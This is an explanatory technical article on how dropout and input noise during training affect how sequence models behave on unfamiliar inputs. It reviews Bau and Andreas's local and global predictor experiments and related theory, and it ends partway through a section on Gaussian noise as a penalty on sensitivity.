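# Dropout and input noise as ways to control how sequence models behave on unfamiliar inputs

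## Dropout, input noise and unfamiliar inputs

Dropout and input noise add randomness to the training of a neural network. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, while input noise corrupts some of the network's input. Engineers use both mainly to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Both also change how the trained network handles inputs unlike any in that data, such as a sentence containing a wrong word or a document longer than any in the training set.

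A sequence model, the kind of network discussed here, reads an ordered series of items and predicts the next item or a second series, such as a translation. Language models are a familiar example, and their items are tokens, each a word or part of a word.

### How a sequence model predicts

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the cat sat on the" it might give "mat" 0.2, "floor" 0.1 and "of" almost nothing. The network first computes a raw score for each token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, write as

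P(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ P(x_t | x_<t),

where x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t.

Training fits the model to data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into scores. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.02 gives about 3.9. The optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the total loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the training text, so it does not directly constrain what the model does on other inputs.

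A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries earlier context in a running summary called the hidden state. At step t, it computes a new state from the old state and the new token, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), and predicts from h_t. Tokens before x_t can affect this prediction only through h_{t−1}. The long short-term memory network and the gated recurrent unit refine f to make it easier to preserve information over many steps.

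*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which keeps a vector for every position instead of a single running summary and mixes these vectors by attention. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, turns the match scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. If three tokens receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 70% of the first value vector, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the model repeats both steps in each layer. When a transformer generates text, a mask blocks attention to later positions. Attention by itself doesn't account for order, so the model also adds a position signal to each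 token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input).

A transformer can retrieve information about a distant word in one attention step, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve that information through every update in between. "Hidden state" refers to the internal values that carry context in either design.

### Overfitting, regularisation and dropout

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) attribute overfitting to complicated relationships that exist in the training sample by chance. A large network trained on limited data learns many of these relationships, which are missing from new data even when it comes from the same source. The usual check is to compare performance on the training set with performance on held-out data. Regularisation is any change to training meant to narrow the gap between the two. Weight decay, a common regulariser, steadily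 shrinks the weights during training. Another method stops training once the held-out score begins to fall.

Dropout regularises by damaging the network at random. In its usual modern form it replaces each value u_i in a vector by

Drop(u)_i = b_i · u_i / (1 − p),

where p is the drop probability and b_i is a fresh random draw that equals 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Take the vector (3, −6, 1.5, 9) with p = 0.25, and suppose the draws come out as (1, 1, 0, 1). The third value vanishes and the others grow by a factor of 1/0.75, which gives (4, −8, 0, 12). On the next training example the draws will differ. The division keeps the average right: the first value becomes 4 three times in four and 0 once in four, for a mean of 3. It does not keep the spread right, since a value that used to be fixed at 3 now jumps between 4 and 0. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length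 Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, treat that leftover variance as a problem in its own right for long inputs.

The older papers use a different convention, which causes some confusion. In Srivastava and colleagues' paper, p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their 0.8 is a drop probability of 0.2. They also leave the surviving values unscaled during training and shrink the weights afterwards, which keeps the average input to the next layer the same.

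Dropout dates from 2012, when Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training case was presented. They worried that units learn to be useful only in combination with particular other units, which works on the training set but fails on new data. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout and a cap on the size of the weights cut this to about 130, and dropping a random 20% of the input pixels as well cut it to about 110. The 2014 paper explained more fully that a network with n units contains 2ⁿ possible "thinned" networks, and that dropout trains a sample of them with shared weights. It also cited a precursor in denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct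 a clean input from a corrupted one. Dropout rates in language work have fallen since, and Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that large models are now commonly trained without dropout.

### Noise on the input

Input noise corrupts the model's input but leaves the prediction targets intact. In a language model, each token is the target at one position and part of the input at later positions, and the noise changes only the input copy. For example, if the training text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the noise hits "sat", the model is still trained to predict "sat" after "the cat", and then to predict "on" from a corrupted version of "the cat sat".

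The form of noise determines what the model reads in place of "sat". Token substitution puts in a random token, usually drawn according to how often each token occurs in the corpus, so the model might see "the cat year". Xie and colleagues call this unigram noising. Token masking puts in a blank symbol, which the model can learn to treat as carrying no information, whereas nothing marks a substituted word as noise. Gaussian noise on embeddings changes vectors instead of words. It adds a small random number to each coordinate of a token's embedding, so the model still receives something close to "sat". The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero, and the width of the curve sets the strength of the noise.

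(Xie and colleagues got their best results from a variant that sometimes corrupts the target too. That goes beyond input noise in the sense used here.)

These methods act at different depths in the network. Substitution and masking change the tokens before the first layer, Gaussian noise acts one step later, and dropout usually acts deeper inside. The location of dropout varies, though, so "dropout 0.1" may refer to rather different methods in two papers. Vaswani and colleagues applied it to the output of each attention and feed-forward block, and also to the sums of embeddings and position signals, at a rate of 0.1 in their base model. Dropout on those sums corrupts the representation of the input itself, so it is close to input noise. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, dropped values from the states of recurrent networks and from the outputs of self-attention,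 which corrupts the model's representation of the context.

Engineers normally turn off dropout and input noise when they put a model to use. Xie and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy text should, strictly speaking, average its predictions over many noisy copies of each test input, but they found that a single clean copy worked well without extra computation. Some researchers do keep dropout on at test time and average many passes, which takes much more computation. When the noise is turned off, it affects the model's later behaviour only through the weights learned in training.

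### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution generalisation, to new examples from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, to examples from a different source. An OOD input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it, so a new sentence is not automatically OOD. Four kinds of OOD input matter for dropout and input noise.

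The smallest departure from familiar input is a single unexpected token. Bau and Andreas give two real examples, a typo on the New York Times homepage that began "The pandemic won't end children can" and the phrase "Let him easter" from a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins, which uses a noun as a verb. The words are common enough separately, but the model's training data didn't include them in these combinations.

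Text can be unfamiliar throughout because it is corrupted, as with misspellings and speech-recognition errors, or because it comes from a new domain, as when a model trained on news is given clean medical notes. Noise during training may resemble misspellings but has no obvious resemblance to medical notes, so success on corrupted text is weak evidence that a model will handle new domains.

A model can also produce its own unfamiliar input. In ordinary training, it predicts each token from the preceding human text, but when it generates, it predicts from tokens it has just produced. One bad token then creates a context that no human would have written, and the model has to base its next prediction on that context.

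Excess length differs from other kinds of unfamiliar input because every sentence in an overlong document may be ordinary, while the positions and the amount of context are new to the model. A transformer receives position signals it never processed in training and spreads its attention over more tokens, and a recurrent network updates its state more times than it did in training. Vasylenko and colleagues define length generalisation as good performance at context lengths unseen in training. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoidal position signals for the original transformer partly because these might extend to longer sequences.

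### Why the training data leave behaviour open

Suppose a training set contains only two phrases, "boiled egg, salt" and "toasted bread, butter", each repeated many times. One model learns to predict the third word from the first, so that "boiled" leads to "salt". Another learns to predict it from the second, so that "bread" leads to "butter". Both models make perfect predictions on the training set and on any held-out sample from the same source. Given "boiled bread", however, the first model predicts "salt" and the second predicts "butter", and more data of the same kind would not show which was right.

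Real networks have millions or billions of weights and far more room for such disagreements. Hinton and colleagues noted in 2012 that many settings of the weights can fit a training set almost perfectly and still make different predictions on new data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) extended this point to inputs unlike ordinary held-out data. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. The predictor it returns can then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

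They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong cue predicts the right answer in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier came to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in the training images, so using it would help any model fit them. Under underspecification, retraining the same model can instead produce a different defect, or none. This matters for regularisers because, where several solutions fit equally well, a small change to training may determine which one the model learns, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Noise can have this effect. For example, sometimes replacing the second word of "boiled egg" at random during training makes a rule based on that word imperfect, but doesn't affect a rule based on the first word.

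McCoy and colleagues measured how differently models trained on the same data can behave on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a transformer already pretrained on general text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On held-out data from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where chance is 50%.

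Such a wide spread is not necessarily typical. The same runs were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories. Pretraining from scratch can also look steadier. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 new runs to an existing family of language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, along with a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities directly and found more variation. The predictions of models that differed only in seed diverged partway through training. They converged again later in the larger models but never did in the smaller ones. Agreement was also less reliable on rare tokens than on frequent ones. This suggests that the seed matters most where training examples are scarce,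 as they are in the extreme for OOD inputs.

### Accuracy, robustness and control

People add noise to training for three different reasons, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

Most of the literature aims for higher accuracy on held-out data from the training source. When Xie and colleagues trained models on the Text8 corpus, masking lowered test perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better) from 123.6 to 110.7. That is a solid gain, but the test did not directly measure how the models handle misspellings or overlong documents.

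Robustness means that performance holds up on OOD inputs. Measuring it requires a stress test, D'Amour and colleagues' term for an evaluation on inputs designed to probe a particular expected behaviour. McCoy's 100 runs had nearly the same held-out accuracy but very different accuracy on the swapped sentences, so a held-out score can't replace a stress test.

To control behaviour, one must go further and choose a training setting that moves it in a predicted direction and by a predicted amount on a stated kind of OOD input. The desired behaviour need not be the "correct" one, and for "boiled bread" there may be no correct one. A speech recogniser could reasonably give more weight to the earlier words, because it may have misrecognised the last. A predictive keyboard should probably follow the word the user typed, however odd. Bau and Andreas suggested that noise might shift a model between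 these two tendencies, and reported small effects in their experiments.

Improved robustness may not be enough to show that dropout or input noise can control how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. If one model trained with dropout beats one trained without it on a stress test, the difference may come from the random seed. Even if the difference holds across many seeds, an engineer can't use it to predict what doubling the drop rate would do. Evidence for control has to include several noise levels, repeated runs at each, and a prediction made before seeing the results.

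## Small experiments: what a model predicts after an unexpected word

Bau and Andreas ran the most direct test of such control, using small networks and mildly unfamiliar inputs, texts that go wrong only at the last token. One of their examples, from a travel magazine, is "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". Based on the last word alone, the name of a food should come soon, but the earlier words suggest that "ate" is probably a mistake for something like "was", so the next word should be one that could follow that.

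Older language models called n-gram models predict from counts of short word sequences. Engineers knew in advance how these models would handle a context that was not in the training data, because they followed an explicit rule. The model drops the earliest words until the remaining ones are common enough to give reliable counts, even if that leaves only the last word. Neural networks have no such explicit rule. Bau and Andreas asked whether they behave as if they had one anyway, and whether noise during training could change that behavior.

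### The local and global predictors

The experiments divide a context into the local context (its last token) and the global context (everything before it). A context is surprising if its last token is common in general but very unlikely after the earlier tokens, and each earlier token is reasonably likely given the tokens before it. These conditions exclude rare words and gibberish, so only the combination is unfamiliar, as with "boiled bread" in the earlier toy example.

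The local predictor keeps the last token and discards the rest:

local(x) = p(x | last token).

A bigram model, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, makes exactly this prediction. After "boiled bread" it gives "butter".

The global predictor keeps the earlier tokens and averages over the last one:

global(x) = Σ_v p(x | earlier tokens, v) · p(v | earlier tokens).

Here v ranges over every token that could have appeared in the last position, and each is weighted by its probability of appearing there. The unexpected token itself has no special influence on the result. After "boiled bread", the global predictor gives "salt" because "egg" is the only word that followed "boiled" in training.

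This amounts to treating the last token as a misprint rather than deleting it. If "ate" in the pizza sentence is a misprint, it replaced some unknown word, and the model has to predict what follows that word. If the intended word was "was", for example, the next might be "delicious". With "ate" deleted, the next word would be "was" itself. Bau and Andreas include a predictor that deletes the token, which they call "ignore", in their supplementary charts.

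(In the abstract of the published conference version, Bau and Andreas call the two predictors "lexical" and "syntactic". "Global" is the safer word for natural text, since the earlier part of a sentence carries its topic as well as its grammar.)

### Linear and log-linear mixtures

A network might also use both sources of information. The simplest way to combine them is a linear mixture,

linear(x) = w · local(x) + (1 − w) · global(x),

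with a weight w between 0 and 1. A log-linear mixture multiplies the probabilities instead:

log-linear(x) = local(x)^a · global(x)^b / Z,

where a and b are weights between 0 and 1, and Z is whatever number makes the results sum to 1. The name comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a weighted sum.

The two mixtures can give very different predictions. Suppose only three tokens can come next. The local predictor gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the global predictor gives 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. An equal linear mixture averages these to (0.305, 0.39, 0.305), which is nearly flat. An equal log-linear mixture, with a and b set to one half, takes the square root of the product of each token's two probabilities, which gives about 0.077, 0.39 and 0.077. Dividing by their total of 0.545 gives roughly (0.14, 0.72, 0.14), so most of the probability goes to the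 middle token, which both predictors ranked second.

A linear mixture gives fairly high probability to any token that has high probability under at least one predictor. A log-linear mixture concentrates on tokens with reasonable probability under both, and a token with zero probability under either predictor gets none. For "boiled bread", no token has nonzero probability under both toy predictors, so a log-linear mixture couldn't produce a prediction without smoothing.

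### Measuring the fit

To score a predictor, Bau and Andreas compare its probabilities with the network's by total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|.

The distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance over all the surprising contexts in the test. A high accuracy therefore means that the predictor describes the network well, whether or not the network's prediction was sensible.

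Continuing the example, suppose a trained network gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20.

| Predictor | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Global | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal linear mixture | 0.305 | 0.39 | 0.305 | 0.79 |
| Equal log-linear mixture | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The local and global predictors tie, and both mixtures do much better. Because the distance can't exceed 1, a predictor that fails badly in a few contexts can still score well overall. Bau and Andreas wanted this property, and they report similar results with another bounded measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

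An accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The floor is the unigram baseline, which ignores the context and predicts every token at its overall frequency. The rough ceiling is the accuracy of predictions from a second copy of the network, retrained on the same data from different starting weights. It serves as a ceiling because no predictor built from the training data alone could predict the quirks that a random seed gives to a particular run. It is only rough because the retrained copy has quirks of its own, so a smoother prediction could in principle be more accurate.

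### Random automata and three natural languages

The cleanest experiments use artificial languages. A finite automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, with a symbol on each arrow, and a random walk along the arrows produces a string. Bau and Andreas generated three automata, each with 8 states and a vocabulary of 128 symbols. Each state leads to about four others, and each symbol appears on about four arrows.

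To make a surprising context, the researchers take a random walk and then append a symbol that isn't on any arrow out of the current state. Such a string has zero probability in the language, so it can't have appeared in training. Suppose the walk has reached state 3. The local predictor predicts whatever can follow the four or so arrows elsewhere in the automaton that carry the odd symbol. The global predictor ignores the symbol and predicts whatever can follow the four or so states that state 3 leads to. Since the researchers know the automaton, they can compute both predictions exactly.

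A symbol and a state leave similar amounts of uncertainty about what comes next, so if a trained network relies more on one predictor, the cause must be the network and its training. The drawback is that four states are half the automaton, so the local and global predictions overlap considerably, both with each other and with the overall symbol frequencies. The accuracies therefore can't differ very much, which matters when interpreting the small effects.

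For natural language, the team used 20,000 sentences of English news from 2007 and two smaller datasets that linguists had annotated for grammar, the Turku Dependency Treebank for Finnish and the Simplified GSD Treebank for Chinese. They chose the languages for contrast, since Finnish has rich word endings and flexible word order, Mandarin has neither, and English is in between. To make each test context, they cut off a real sentence at a random point and added one of the 198 most common tokens, using only tokens that their best trained model gave a probability below 1/198 at that point.

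These contexts are less clean than the automaton strings. A token with a probability just below 1/198, about half a percent, is unlikely but far from impossible. English and Finnish tokens can also be pieces of words, so the "unexpected word" was sometimes a fragment. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so the researchers had to estimate both predictors. They estimated the local one from counts of adjacent tokens in the training set. For the global one, they trained a second network, took its 15 most likely tokens for the last place, and averaged its predictions after each. They used a second network so that the first one's behaviour after surprising tokens wouldn't affect the prediction it was supposed to match. Fifteen candidates cover only part of the possibilities, though, especially where the next token is hard to guess.

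Bau and Andreas used small networks. For the automata, they trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) with one hidden layer of 256 values, and transformers with four attention layers, on 128,000 strings. For natural text, they used two-layer GRUs with 1,024 values per layer and two-layer transformers with 512. They scored each predictor on 100 surprising contexts for the automata and 200 for the natural languages, and repeated the comparison over five random restarts for the GRUs and four for the transformers.

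### Which predictor fits which language

The local predictor fits the networks well on the automata and English but poorly on Finnish and Chinese, where the global predictor fits better.

That split is hard to explain. Finnish and Chinese are at opposite extremes in word endings and word order, with English between them, so neither trait can account for it. Bau and Andreas conclude that which predictor does better depends on some property of the training data, which they did not identify. The corpora also differ in more than language. The English text is all news, while the other two are treebanks, and the Chinese data came already divided into words, while an algorithm split the English and Finnish into pieces. With one corpus per language, the experiment can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of its corpus.

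Mixtures usually beat both predictors, often by a wide margin, and the log-linear form does slightly better than the linear one. When the two log-linear exponents have to sum to 1, a nearly even blend works best for English, while blends closer to the global predictor work best for Finnish and Chinese. GRUs are generally easier to predict than transformers. In several cases, the mixtures are almost as accurate as a retrained copy.

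This last result is the most impressive in the paper, but it needs careful interpretation. Bau and Andreas published the accuracies only as charts. On the supplementary charts for English GRUs, which include the retrained copy, the labels on the accuracy axes run from about 0.25 to 0.65. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to an average distance of 0.35, so two English GRUs that differed only in their starting weights seem to have placed at least about a third of their probability differently after a surprising token. A mixture that approaches the retrained copy's accuracy captures most of what the training data determine, but much of what any single network does still depends on chance.

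Bau and Andreas also gave the mixtures an advantage by choosing the mixing weights that best fit the same contexts they reported results on. A weight of 0 or 1 turns a mixture back into one of the original predictors, so a mixture fitted this way can't fit those contexts worse than either predictor. Only the size of an improvement is therefore informative. Large improvements are probably real, because one or two fitted weights can't overfit hundreds of sets of probabilities by much. The log-linear mixture's slight edge over the linear one is weaker evidence, because it has two adjustable weights instead of one.

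An intermediate linear mixture that clearly fits best is evidence that the networks combine the local and global predictions in a single output, rather than following one in some contexts and the other in the rest. If a network only switched between them, increasing w would reduce the error at a constant rate in contexts where it follows the local prediction and raise it at a constant rate in the others. The total error would then be linear in w, so the best w would be 0 or 1. On natural text, part of the mixture's advantage could also come from averaging two imperfect estimates, which tends to cancel their errors. This caveat doesn't apply to the automata, where the researchers calculated both predictors exactly.

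The need to fit the weight also limits its use for predicting a model's behaviour. An engineer working with a new language would not know the weight beforehand and could not guess it reliably, since English and Finnish ended up on different sides for reasons nobody has identified. A fairer test would fit the weight on one set of surprising contexts and use it to predict the network's behaviour on another set, or on another corpus in the same language.

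### What noise did to the balance

Bau and Andreas then added noise to training and looked for changes in the fit. They used token substitution in one set of runs and state dropout, which acts on hidden states and self-attention outputs, in another. They used no noise when training the network that supplies the global predictor, so they compared all the models against the same predictor.

The pattern of results was as follows.

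| Noise in training | Global predictor's accuracy | Local predictor's accuracy | Unigram baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token substitution, natural languages | Modest rise | Falls in some cases | Rises about as much as the global predictor's |
| Token substitution, automata | Modest rise | Falls in some cases | No rise |
| State dropout, all languages | Often falls | Rises | Often falls |

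Corrupting the tokens favours the global predictor, while damaging the network's memory of the context favours the local one. In each case the model relies less on the source of information that the noise makes less dependable, an intuition that has a mathematical counterpart. Bau and Andreas describe the effects as small. Their claims about substitution are a little stronger in the main text, where they report a modest gain for the global predictor across languages, than in the chart's caption, where they write only that substitution "sometimes" improves it.

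The authors point out another problem with the substitution result for natural languages, which is that the unigram baseline improved as much as the global predictor did. The unigram baseline doesn't use context, so when it describes a network better, the network has probably started to rely less on context of every kind.

This is enough by itself to raise the global predictor's accuracy. In an invented example, three tokens have overall frequencies of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. In some surprising context, the global predictor gives (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) and the local one gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A network trained without noise predicts (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), so the global predictor has an accuracy of 0.60 and the local one 0.80. Now suppose that noise makes the network's prediction more cautious by moving it halfway towards the overall frequencies, to (0.35, 0.275, 0.375). The global predictor's accuracy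 rises to 0.75 and the local one's drops to 0.65. The network uses the earlier tokens no more than before, even though it seems to have switched its reliance to them from the last token. The sign of this is that the unigram baseline's accuracy rises by the same amount as the global predictor's, from 0.70 to 0.85.

Token substitution plausibly pushes a network's predictions toward the overall token frequencies because it corrupts the earlier tokens as well as the last one. If a fifth of all input tokens are random, the whole context is a less reliable guide to the next token, so predictions closer to those frequencies give a lower loss.

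The automata provide better evidence. The global predictor gained there while the unigram baseline did not, so a general drop in the use of context can't explain the result. The case for state dropout is also stronger, because the local predictor gained in every setting and the unigram baseline often got worse. A network that was only using context less would have moved towards the baseline. Together, these results support a small but real shift towards local prediction under state dropout, and towards global prediction under token substitution in artificial languages. It remains unclear whether substitution causes a real shift on natural text. One way to find out would be to fit a mixture of local, global and unigram predictors, because less use of context would show up as a higher unigram weight.

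It is unclear how far these results apply to larger language models. All the noise experiments on natural languages used GRUs. Bau and Andreas trained transformers with noise only on the automata, where they report mostly similar trends. They did not test noise in a transformer trained on natural text, the combination of most practical interest today. The models were also very small and trained on little data, with up to 15 passes over the same sentences in the natural-language runs. Overfitting is a serious risk under those conditions, and noise may have a different effect on a large model trained on most of its text only once.

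The experiments provide only partial evidence for control. They cover a range of noise levels, use a clearly defined kind of unfamiliar input, and find effects in a consistent direction. But the charts plot each predictor's accuracy against the noise level rather than the mixing weight, so an engineer could not use them to find the substitution rate that would move a model from an even blend to one that was 70% global. Bau and Andreas also didn't predict the size of any shift before measuring it. Their abstract concludes that aspects of generalisation "can be understood and controlled", which is a generous reading of effects that they elsewhere call small.

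### Why a product of the two predictors might arise

Proposition 1, the paper's theoretical result, shows that under certain conditions, a simple kind of model must behave roughly like a log-linear mixture in surprising contexts. It does not cover dropout or token substitution.

The model is log-linear and much simpler than a neural network. It scores each candidate token by adding up weights, one for every feature present in the context, and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. Bau and Andreas assume three types of feature, which identify the global context as a whole, the last token, and the particular pair of the two. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero.

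In a surprising context, the pair is new. The training data never gave the model a reason to move that pair's weights away from zero, and the penalty keeps them there. The score of each token is then just the sum of two weights, one from the global context and one from the last token. Softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(global weight + local weight) = exp(global weight) · exp(local weight).

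After normalisation, this has the form of a log-linear mixture with both exponents equal to 1.

One gap remains. The full model learned these weights together with the pair features, so they may differ from the weights that a purely global or purely local model would learn. To close the gap, Bau and Andreas assume that the single-source models do almost as well on the training data, with probabilities that differ from the full model's by less than ε on average. They show that each weight then differs by at most ε/λ. Two weights enter the score, which can raise the numerator of a softmax probability by a factor of up to e^(2ε/λ) and shrink the denominator by the same factor. Put together, the model's probability for any token differs from the normalised product by less than

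e^(4ε/λ) − 1.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the bound is about 0.04, so the product is a close match. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 6.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound is below 1 only when ε is less than about 0.17λ.

A difference of 0.04 may also be a weaker result than it sounds, because most probabilities are far smaller than that when the vocabulary has thousands of tokens. An earlier step in the proof gives a stronger one, that the error is at most e^(4ε/λ) − 1 times the product's probability. In the favourable case, every token's probability is therefore within about 4% of the value the product predicts.

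But the favourable case is hard to reach. The proof uses ε to bound a sum over training examples, although ε describes an average. This step is valid if the training loss is also an average. If the loss is a plain sum, as the proposition writes it, the bound must include the number of examples. If the loss is an average, λ = 1 is an extremely heavy penalty. The proof's formula for the weights implies that no weight can exceed 1/λ in size, so with λ = 1 a token's score in a surprising context must lie between −2 and 2. With a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, the size used for English, no token could then have a probability above about 0.3%, and the model would be useless for predicting text. A smaller λ allows sharper predictions, but ε must then be much smaller to keep the bound informative.

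A small ε requires the last token alone and the earlier tokens alone to each predict nearly as well as the entire context. Bau and Andreas acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, that the three types of feature may not resemble what deep networks compute, and that the bound is weak in absolute terms.

The proposition also leaves the exponents unexplained. In the earlier example, exponents of 1 turn the mixture into about (0.04, 0.93, 0.04), much sharper than the (0.14, 0.72, 0.14) that comes from exponents of one half. The penalty flattens the proposition's predictors, so their product need not be so extreme, but the result doesn't explain why nearly even weights summing to 1 fitted English, or why Finnish and Chinese fall on the global side. It still gives a useful intuition about the mixture's form. When a softmax model has learned separate weights for two sources of information and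 nothing about their combination, it will multiply their predictions. The argument works for any two overlapping sets of features, such as a document's topic and its grammar.

### Later work on larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated the noise experiments between 2022 and 2026, on small or large models. But later researchers have returned to the question of whether simple statistical rules can describe a network's predictions.

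The closest match is Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), which mainly studies transformers with 160 million parameters. They were trained on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Nguyen's rules take a context of up to seven tokens and either keep each token, drop it, or average over everything that could have stood in its place. The local predictor belongs to this family because it keeps the last token and drops the others. So does a short-range version of the global predictor, which keeps the earlier tokens and averages over the last. Nguyen also measures fit by total variation distance, which makes the two projects easy to compare.

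These larger models show signs of back-off, the n-gram method that inspired the local predictor. When a full context was rare in the training data, the transformer's prediction often matched a rule based on a shorter stretch of it. The rules matched best where five training runs, which differed only in the order of the data, agreed with one another, and they tended to fail where the runs disagreed. This resembles Bau and Andreas's experiments, where the retrained copies set a limit on what any predictor could achieve. The best rule and the transformer had the same top choice for the next token 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

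These percentages depend on choosing the best of up to 378 rules for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it can't be used to predict which rule will apply. In that respect, it is a looser test than a mixture with one set of weights for a whole language. The study also used ordinary text, without surprising last tokens or added noise, so it supports the general idea that transformers fall back on parts of their context but doesn't test the effect of noise.

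Another study is relevant to why networks might favour the last token. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measured m-local entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when only the m − 1 symbols before it are known. For m = 2, this is the average uncertainty in the local predictor's predictions.

They then altered English in ways that change its local entropy and little else, such as reversing every sentence or moving all the words in even positions to the front. Because these changes are fixed and reversible, the total uncertainty of the language stays the same, but neighbouring words become better or worse predictors of each other. Transformers and long short-term memory networks both learned the altered languages less well as the local entropy rose, and experiments with randomly generated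 automata gave the same result.

Someya and colleagues studied how easily networks learn a language, not what they do after an impossible token. Still, a general bias towards local statistics would help explain why the networks in the 2021 experiments followed the last symbol even on automata balanced to favour neither side. It might also help explain why the results differed between languages. If the last token narrows down the next one more in the English corpus than in the Finnish and Chinese ones, we would expect networks to favour local context only in English. Computing the entropy of the three corpora would be an easy way to check whether the last token does this.

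## Theory: why noise changes which cues a model relies on

In the small experiments, networks relied less on whichever source of information the noise corrupted. A few simple models, which need only algebra and Bayes' rule, predict shifts in the same direction, but larger than those Bau and Andreas measured.

### Gaussian noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Consider a network with one input number x and one output y(x), which learns to match a target t under squared error. During training, an engineer adds a small random number ξ to x, with mean zero and variance η². Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does on average. For small ξ, a Taylor expansion gives

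y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·y′(x) + ½ξ²·y″(x),

where y′ is the slope of the output and y″ its curvature. Putting this into the loss ½(y(x + ξ) − t)² and averaging over ξ gives

½(y − t)² + ½η²·(y′)² + ½η²·(y − t)·y″.

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second grows with the slope. The third can be negative, which would make it a strange penalty, but it drops out at the solution. A flexible network with plenty of data outputs nearly the average target for each x, with an error of order η². Averaged over the targets, the third term is therefore of order η⁴, which is negligible when the noise is small. So training with noise amounts to minimising

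ordinary loss + ½η²·(y′)².

With many inputs, the penalty sums the squared slopes for all of them. Each slope measures how much the output changes when that input changes, so the noise penalises sensitivity. For a linear model y = wx, the slope is w and the penalty is ½η²w², which is weight decay. For this model, the equivalence is exact for noise of any size.

Bishop also treats the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no predictions, where the penalty divides the squared slope of the output y by y(1 − y). If the network computes a raw score and squashes it into a probability y, this equals the squared slope of the score multiplied by y(1 − y). That factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to its input or more confident in its predictions.

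Bishop gives every input the same amount of noise. If one cue instead receives noise with variance 0.04 and another receives noise with variance 0.01, the same sensitivity raises the loss four times as much for the first cue. When both cues predict the target equally well, the network can lower its loss by relying more on the less noisy one.

However, the penalty is an average over the *training* inputs, and small noise reaches only their immediate neighbourhood. The penalty therefore flattens the function near those inputs but doesn't constrain its slope far away. This analysis applies to small Gaussian noise on embeddings but not to token substitution, because Bishop's expansion assumes small noise and substitution moves the input all the way to another token's vector.

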